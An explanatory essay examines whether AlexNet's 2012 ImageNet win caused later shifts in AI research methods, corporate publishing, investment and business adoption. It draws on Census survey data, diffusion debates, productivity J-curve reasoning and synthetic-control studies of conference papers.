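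Large firms were much more likely to use AI, so the share rises to just over 18% when each firm counts in proportion to its number of employees. This weighted figure is the share of employees who work for a firm that uses AI. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and one has 110. If only the largest uses AI, 10% of the firms use it, but 55% of the employees work for a firm that does. Neither figure shows how many people work with AI themselves, because a company of thousands may use it in only one department.

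Most very large firms reported at least some use of AI technologies, which appeared in every sector. Use was concentrated in certain cities, including San Francisco, San Antonio and Nashville, according to MIT Sloan. The same article quotes McElheran as saying that AI is "harder to do than people seem interested in discussing."

Of the five technologies on the list, machine vision and voice recognition are the closest to the advances of 2011 and 2012. Each must have had fewer users than all five together, so at most a few per cent of firms had adopted these methods six years on, when almost anyone with a smartphone could use them. The survey asked firms about their business and is unlikely to have picked up an employee who dictated a message to a phone. It also had no earlier round, so it doesn't show how adoption had changed.

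### Business use since 2022

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, which is a deep network trained to continue text. The share of businesses paying for AI jumped after the launch and has risen steadily since, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

In September 2023, the Census Bureau began asking about AI every two weeks. Tabarrok (2026) gives the early figures in *AI and Employment*, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the recent ones.

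| Survey period | What the question asked about | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | about 10% |
| 3–16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| 21 September–4 October 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| 19 October–1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

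The jump in November 2025 came from the new wording. A firm that used AI only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Under the old wording, the share of firms answering yes had been growing by about 3 percentage points a year, so by AI Impacts' formula, the new wording alone put the series about two and a half years ahead of its trend. The second change came in October 2026, after a presidential order renamed AI, and the answers have barely changed so far. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, notes that the new question still explains that the term used to be artificial intelligence.

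The share has grown quickly but fairly evenly under each wording of the question, by nearly 60% a year under the first and about 50% a year under the second. It rose by about 8 percentage points a year under the second wording, compared with 3 under the first, partly because the second question was broader.

The 3.7% figure for 2023 is lower than the one for 2018, but the two surveys measured different things. The later one covered only AI use in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks, while the earlier one listed five specific technologies. The lower figure therefore does not show that firms stopped using AI. No series runs from 2012 to the present, or even from 2018.

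Other counts are much higher than the Census Bureau's. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but the data come from Ramp, a payments company whose customers may not resemble American firms overall. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Census Bureau has by far the largest sample, about 1.2 million businesses, but only around 10% answered its detailed questions on AI in the winter of 2025–26.

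Those detailed questions help separate language models from the older uses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52% of firms using AI used it in sales and marketing, the most common business function, followed by strategy and IT. Production, distribution and sourcing, where a firm would have inspection cameras or self-driving vehicles, were among the least common. Where workers used generative AI, the main tasks were writing or editing (85%), searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%).

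Most of the growth since 2023 is probably language-model use. Chatbots are deep networks and so part of the same history as AlexNet, but a firm that began using one in 2024 was responding to a product that had not existed two years earlier. Counting that firm as a late adopter of the 2012 methods would make the spread of those methods look longer and larger than it was.

### How fast diffusion can go

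In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four stages that discussions of AI often treat as one. Invention is the development of new methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption spreads, and it may require changes in laws, habits and how firms work. AlexNet was an invention, Google's photo search was an innovation, and a hospital that buys software for reading scans is an adopter.

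Narayanan and Kapoor expect each stage to have its own speed limit, and the later ones to take decades. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work, which also meant new training and often new factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect further delay in uses where mistakes are dangerous, because people will want evidence that a system is safe.

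They also object to counting everyone who has tried a chatbot as an adopter, and the survey by Yotzov and colleagues supports this objection. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. In the Census Bureau's survey, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer functions.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the writer Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that professionals such as doctors and lawyers had taken up chatbots without waiting for their institutions to redesign anything. A second argument for fast diffusion is that a future AI that works like a capable new employee could learn how a firm operates and might do much of the reorganising itself, whereas an electric motor could not rearrange the factory around it.

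The American figures give the first argument some support. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function, so some of this use must have started with employees. But firms as a whole anticipated the growth in use. In the same survey, conducted around the end of 2025, they expected use to reach 22% within six months, and Kent Applied's table shows 21.7% in late June 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match between expected and actual use for the first half of 2025.

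The slow account fits image and speech recognition well, because so few firms used them after six years. Language models have clearly spread faster. If the broader question still raises the share of firms answering yes by the same proportion as in November 2025, about 14% would now say yes to the original question, almost four times as many as three years ago. That is fast for a business technology, though most firms still don't use it. Neither set of figures can settle the argument about AI that can reorganise a firm by itself, because that argument concerns systems more capable than those most firms used in these years.

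### Productivity

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer a reason why even a very useful technology may not show up in productivity figures for years. They argue that a general-purpose technology, one that can be used across most of the economy, benefits firms only after they have invested in new processes, skills and ways of organising work. National accounts record most of the cost of this investment but little of what it creates.

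Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make 10 units a year. Then 10 of them spend a year redesigning the work around a new tool instead of making goods. Output falls from 1,000 units to 900, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the redesign has value. The next year all 100 make goods again, and the new process lets each make 10.5 units. Measured productivity rises by almost 17%, although the real improvement since the start is 5%. The dip followed by the rise gives the curve its J shape.

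In simplified form, the error in measured growth is

true growth − measured growth ≈ a × (growth of hidden investment) − b × (growth of hidden capital)

Hidden investment is the yearly effort that the accounts miss, and a is its size relative to output. Hidden capital is everything this effort has built up, and b is the share of output it earns. Early on, hidden investment may be 2% of output and growing by 50% a year, while hidden capital earns 0.5% of output and grows by 40% a year. Measured growth is then 0.8 percentage points too low. Later, hidden investment stops growing, while hidden capital earns 3% of output and still grows by 10% a year. Measured growth is then 0.3 percentage points too high.

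Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the idea to computer hardware and software in the United States. When they counted the hidden investment, they estimated that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) was 15.9% higher than the official level by the end of 2017. The estimate is based on decades of data about computers in general and provides little evidence about deep learning. The theory also makes a new technology hard to judge, because weak productivity growth could mean either that firms are investing in it or that it isn't much use.

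In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

The latest official figure for productivity growth is not especially high either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Nobody can credit that growth to the breakthroughs of 2012, because output per hour also depends on investment in other equipment, which industries are growing, and whether firms are hiring or laying off staff. The figure does not separate the effect of any kind of AI from these other influences, and the AI that firms have adopted most recently is mainly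 language models.

Even a real effect of the earlier methods on national productivity would have been too small to see. If every firm using AI in 2018 had become 2% more productive because of it, national productivity would have been roughly 0.36% higher, since these firms employed about 18% of workers. Spread over the six years since AlexNet, that is 0.06 percentage points a year, which is less than the normal year-to-year variation in productivity growth.

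## Whether the contest result caused the later changes

Most of the changes in research methods, hiring and products came after October 2012, but that doesn't mean the contest result caused them. Three explanations are plausible, and each predicts different dates and different evidence in the record.

### Trigger, computing or speech

The usual explanation is that AlexNet's win triggered the later changes. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that writers commonly describe it this way, and Bao and colleagues treat 2013 as the first year of the shift for the same reason. On this account, the result changed what people believed about neural networks. The changes should therefore begin after October 2012 among people who followed the contest, then spread to others. People who switched to neural networks should also mention AlexNet.

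A rival explanation is that cheaper computing and larger datasets caused all the changes, including AlexNet itself. If so, deep networks should have begun to outperform other methods in several fields independently at around the same time, with the first signs appearing before 2012. Another team would also have soon produced a similar result if AlexNet had never existed.

The remaining explanation is that results in speech recognition had already persuaded the large companies to pursue deep learning. Google and Microsoft had working speech networks before the contest, and Google Brain dates from 2011. If this explanation is right, the companies should have been hiring and building before October 2012, mainly for speech, and the contest should have made little difference to their plans.

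All three could be partly right. Computing might explain why the change came in the 2010s, and the contest why it came in 2012 rather than 2014. The useful question for each series is how much later it would have changed without the contest.

Cheap computing and plenty of data were evidently not enough by themselves to cause the changes. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, nobody entered a deep learning model in the 2010 or 2011 rounds, although the photographs were free and researchers had been training neural networks on graphics processors since 2006. The contest can't have started all of the changes either, because some of the work on speech came before it.

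### Firms at AI conferences

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) is the most ambitious attempt to measure an effect of the contest. Its dataset contains 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences cover AI, machine learning, vision or language, and the other 47 cover subjects such as databases, cryptography and operating systems.

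Part of their evidence is a change in the vocabulary of AI papers. They weighted the terms in each abstract with the kind of formula that Bao and colleagues used to pick keywords:

weight = (uses of the term / all terms in the abstract) × log(all abstracts / abstracts containing the term)

A term that makes up 2% of an abstract has a weight of 0.092, using natural logarithms, if it appears in one abstract in 100, but only 0.014 if it appears in half of all abstracts. Ahmed and Wahed added up each term's weights and divided by the total for all terms. At NeurIPS, "convolutional neural network" and "recurrent neural network" had very little weight before 2012 but were prominent afterwards, while support vector machines, feature selection and Bayesian methods declined. AAAI, a general AI conference, showed a similar pattern. The comparison pools all the years on each side of 2012, so it can't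 show whether the vocabulary changed in 2013 or in 2016.

The study mainly tested whether deep learning led companies to publish more AI research. The number of company papers could have risen for other reasons, such as a general revival of corporate research, so the study needed an estimate of how many would have appeared at the AI conferences without deep learning. It used the generalised synthetic control method to build this estimate from the 47 conferences less exposed to deep learning.

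1. For each conference and year, count the papers with at least one author from a company.
2. Use the 47 other conferences to find a few patterns over time that many of them share, such as a gradual rise in company papers.
3. Use the years before 2012 to work out how strongly each AI conference followed each pattern.
4. Assume that each AI conference would have gone on following the patterns just as strongly, and predict its number of company papers from 2012 on.
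5. Subtract the predictions from the actual numbers and average the differences.

The prediction for conference i in year t is

predicted papers = αᵢ + ηₜ + β × (total papers) + λᵢ × fₜ

Here αᵢ is the conference's usual level, ηₜ is a change common to all conferences that year, fₜ is a shared pattern, and λᵢ is how strongly the conference follows that pattern. The β term accounts for growth in the conference's size. With ηₜ and the β term left out, suppose a conference has a usual level of 10 company papers and gains 2 for each unit of the pattern. If the pattern reaches 8 in 2016, the predicted number is 26. If the conference actually had 60, the estimated effect is 34.

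A simpler method, difference-in-differences, compares the average change in the two groups of conferences. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Ahmed and Wahed could not confirm this from the earlier years, so they chose a method that lets each conference respond differently to the shared patterns.

| Authors' organisation | Estimated change in papers per AI conference per year |
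|---|---|
| Any company | +46.6 |
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 |
| Other companies in the Fortune Global 500 | −0.9 (no clear effect) |
| Any company except the ten largest in technology | +19.9 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

The groups overlap because many papers have authors from several kinds of organisation. For scale, companies had authors on an average of 42 papers per conference per year across the whole dataset. Much of the increase came from joint work. Papers that companies wrote with universities rose by about 41 per conference, while those by companies alone rose by 8. When Ahmed and Wahed split the credit for each paper among its authors, the increase for companies fell from 47 to 26.

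The averages don't show how the effect grew over time. For the large technology companies, it was small from 2012 to 2014 and much larger from 2016, reaching around 180 papers per conference in 2019. If the contest caused this increase, most of its effect took at least four years to appear.

### How much of that belongs to the contest

To attribute the increase to the contest, Ahmed and Wahed have to assume that the result was a surprise, that the other 47 conferences show what would have happened without it, and that nothing else from 2012 on affected AI research differently from research at those conferences.

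The surprise is fairly well documented, at least for vision. The second assumption is less certain, because the comparison group includes robotics, graphics and web search conferences, which deep learning also reached. If deep learning increased the number of company papers at those conferences, the predictions are too high and the estimated effect is too small. But companies may have moved researchers from other subjects into AI, which would make the estimated effect too large. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge this bias, particularly for the later years.

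Two kinds of placebo test checked for an effect where there should be none. Pretending that the contest had happened in 2009 produced no significant departure from the prediction between 2009 and 2012 (p = 0.342). Treating software engineering conferences as if they were the AI ones also produced no visible effect. These tests make it less likely that the method produces false increases or that company participation was already rising sharply before the contest. They can't distinguish a start in 2012 from one in 2013 or 2014. The method also counts 2012 as a year after the contest, although nearly all of that year's papers were written before the result came out in October.

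The third assumption is the weakest. Graphics processors became cheaper for everyone, but they were far more useful for training neural networks than for proving theorems about cryptography. So even without a contest, cheaper computing would have led companies to publish more papers at AI conferences but not at the others. Ahmed and Wahed mostly attribute their result to deep learning's unexpected rise, which is a better explanation than a single contest.

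They also present evidence that computing mattered. Using OpenAI's yearly estimates of the computing power behind the best-known AI systems, they found that a rise of one standard deviation went with 29 more company papers per AI conference. This is weak evidence, since there are only 20 yearly values and the highest come at the end. Anything else that rose sharply in the late 2010s, such as salaries for AI researchers, would show a similar link. Rich companies and universities gained while lower-ranked universities lost, which also fits the computing explanation, but richer organisations could afford to pay staff more too.

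None of the 57 conferences specialises in speech, so the study can't test whether speech started the shift. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (Ochiai and Matsuo, 2025) includes two speech conferences. It compares 2007–2011 with 2013–2017 and calculates how much more the number of neural network papers grew than the number of other papers in the same field. The estimated effect was 42% in vision and 35% in language research, but only 6% in speech. Speech researchers had adopted deep networks before 2012, which could explain the small effect in their field. But the effect was similarly small in general machine learning (6%) and data mining (4%), which had no such early start.

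Ochiai and Matsuo's difference-in-differences percentages are poor estimates of what the contest caused, because the two groups of papers were already on different trends before 2012 in every field except general AI. Their result on citations in speech research is more informative because the two groups' earlier trends matched. After 2012, the share of speech papers citing vision research rose by 17 percentage points more among papers on neural networks than among other papers. Ochiai and Matsuo point to a 2013 overview of speech research, co-written by Hinton, that cited AlexNet for the success of convolutional networks in vision. So speech research later borrowed from vision, although it had taken up deep neural networks first.

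### A turn that seems to start in 2009

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) dates the shift to before the 2012 contest. It sorts 95,840 journal articles and books from 1990 to 2015 into symbolic systems (which follow explicit rules), robotics, learning systems (such as neural networks) and general AI. Learning made up 61% of the total. From 2009, learning papers outside computer science journals rose steeply, more than doubling in seven years to just under half of all AI publications.

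Between 2004–2006 and 2013–2015, learning papers grew fastest in applied sciences, rising by 258% in neurology, 133% in biology and 123% in medicine, compared with 18% in computer science. Researchers outside the United States led the rise that began in 2009, and American researchers caught up only around 2013.

If these papers used deep learning, the contest came three years too late to have started the trend, but many of them probably didn't. Cockburn and colleagues identified learning papers by terms that include "machine learning", "neural networks" and even "decision-making", so an article about a small neural network like those of the 1990s would count. They also classified "computer vision" under robotics and "natural language processing" under symbolic systems, so the learning group leaves out many papers from the fields that deep learning changed most. Their data also lacks most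 conference papers, which include much of computer scientists' most important work.

The 2009 turn is therefore better evidence of scientists' growing interest in learning from data in general. It suggests that applied sciences were already looking for such methods when deep learning arrived, which fits the computing and data explanation. But Bianchini and colleagues searched a larger database for neural network terms and found growth slowing around 2010, so even this earlier turn depends on what one counts. Cockburn and colleagues single out the ImageNet result as an example of surprisingly large progress, and don't claim that the later shift would have been the same without it.

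### How attention improved the scores

The other changes also affected the contest. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points a year before 2012 and by about 4.9 points a year afterwards. AlexNet's win brought more teams, experienced engineers and computing power to the problem, which probably explains part of the faster decline.

The winning error rate can fall a lot just because more teams try a method. One team entered a convolutional network in 2012, and 16 did in the 2013 classification task. Suppose the method didn't improve, and the error rates of such networks were normally distributed around 17% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A single entry would have an average error of 17%, but the best of 16 would average about 11.7%. The actual winning error fell from 16.4% to 11.7%.

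The close match is partly luck, since the 3 points are only an illustration. The calculation also treats AlexNet as a typical entry, but its makers had probably taken more care than many of the teams that copied them, so the real effect of more attempts was likely smaller. Teams' scores differed largely because they tried different ideas, not by chance alone, so attention led to progress by getting more ideas tried.

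Large companies also entered the contest. Google won in 2014 and Microsoft in 2015, with far more computing power available than AlexNet's two gaming cards. Researchers used ImageNet scores to decide which techniques to adopt. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives two examples, dropout, which AlexNet had used, and batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the numbers inside a network during training. Both spread because they improved ImageNet results. By 2015 the best reported error was 3.57%. A score tends to improve faster when researchers choose their techniques to improve it.

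The 2012 score is therefore a cleaner measure of the new method's strength than the 2013 and 2014 scores, which also reflect the effort the method attracted. In a regression with a break in 2012, the estimated effect of the break includes both.

### Jumps from spending and jumps from ideas

Commenters on the LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* argued about a similar distinction. The post had suggested that GPT-3 might be a jump in progress. One commenter replied that OpenAI had built a larger model because earlier results predicted how much better it would be. The commenter argued that any jump came from a sudden rise in spending, which they considered quite different from a jump in technology. Another pointed out that several of the jumps in AI Impacts' collection also came from spending. The first commenter didn't dispute this, but still wanted to distinguish the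 two kinds of jump, because outsiders can often judge whether a sudden rise in spending is plausible.

The commenter imagined a secret project that spent $1 trillion when the largest known ones cost about $100 million, which would make it 10,000 times as large. That is slightly under four years of growth at the 3.4-month doubling time in OpenAI's compute analysis, and just over six years at the 5.7-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for a longer period. Spending was already growing so fast that even this project would fall short of AI Impacts' 10-year threshold.

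AlexNet was cheap to train. It was new because it combined mostly old ingredients at a scale few people had thought worth trying. AlphaGo was closer to a jump in spending, since DeepMind used far more computing power than others did at the time. Progress in ImageNet scores after 2012 falls somewhere between the two.

But the distinction is less clear than the commenter suggests. AlexNet could be cheap because the games industry had paid to develop graphics processors and Li's group had paid for the labels. According to the computing explanation, a jump appears to come from an idea when years of other people's spending finally make an old idea work.

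### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Dated internal company records would help most. If results in speech recognition had already persuaded Google and Microsoft, their budgets and job offers for neural network researchers should have risen in 2010 and 2011, mostly in speech teams. If the contest persuaded them, the rise should have come in the months after October 2012 and included vision teams. Yearly totals of investment or job advertisements are too coarse to distinguish the two.

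To help separate the trigger explanation from the computing one, researchers could compare vision groups that sent people to the Florence workshop with groups that did not but had similar computers and research interests. If the result itself changed minds, the groups that attended should have switched to deep learning sooner, whereas attendance should make little difference if everyone was responding to cheaper hardware. The comparison would have to account for earlier interest in large-scale recognition, which made groups more likely to attend.

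A third kind of evidence would be drafts or code from the summer of 2012 showing that several other groups were already training large convolutional networks on ImageNet. That would suggest AlexNet brought the change forward by only months. DanNet's wins in 2011 make this plausible. But at their own rate of progress, the best hand-crafted systems would have taken another four or five years to reach AlexNet's score, so the old method could have lasted much longer if no group had built such a network.

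### The series best tied to the contest

Of the four series, researchers' choice of method is the most strongly linked to the contest, especially in computer vision. The change came after the result and began among the people closest to it. Most of the classification teams that used convolutional networks in 2013 referred to the Toronto team's work, and in object detection, R-CNN reused AlexNet's design. Cheaper computing explains why these groups could copy the network, but it doesn't explain why so many chose the same one within a year.

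The 2012 test score is the contest result, so the question of cause applies only to the later scores. AlexNet contributed much to those scores through its design and the attention it drew, but nobody has separated the two effects.

The contest result is strongly linked to a few deals but only weakly to total investment in AI companies. Ahmed and Wahed quote Krizhevsky's recollection that acquisition offers came "very quickly" after the result. Work on speech recognition may also have contributed to those offers, since Hinton had just written a joint paper on it with researchers from Microsoft, Google and IBM, and two of those companies bid for his start-up. Total investment didn't speed up until 2017, by which time AlphaGo and neural translation had given investors other reasons to invest.

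Of these changes, use is the least closely connected to the contest result. Google's photo search came directly from AlexNet, but speech recognition on Android phones came before it. Translation is linked indirectly, since Sutskever joined Google when it bought DNNresearch and then co-wrote the 2014 translation paper. For hospitals, factories and most other firms, so many other conditions had to be met that a different winner in 2012 would probably have made little difference to when they began using the technology.
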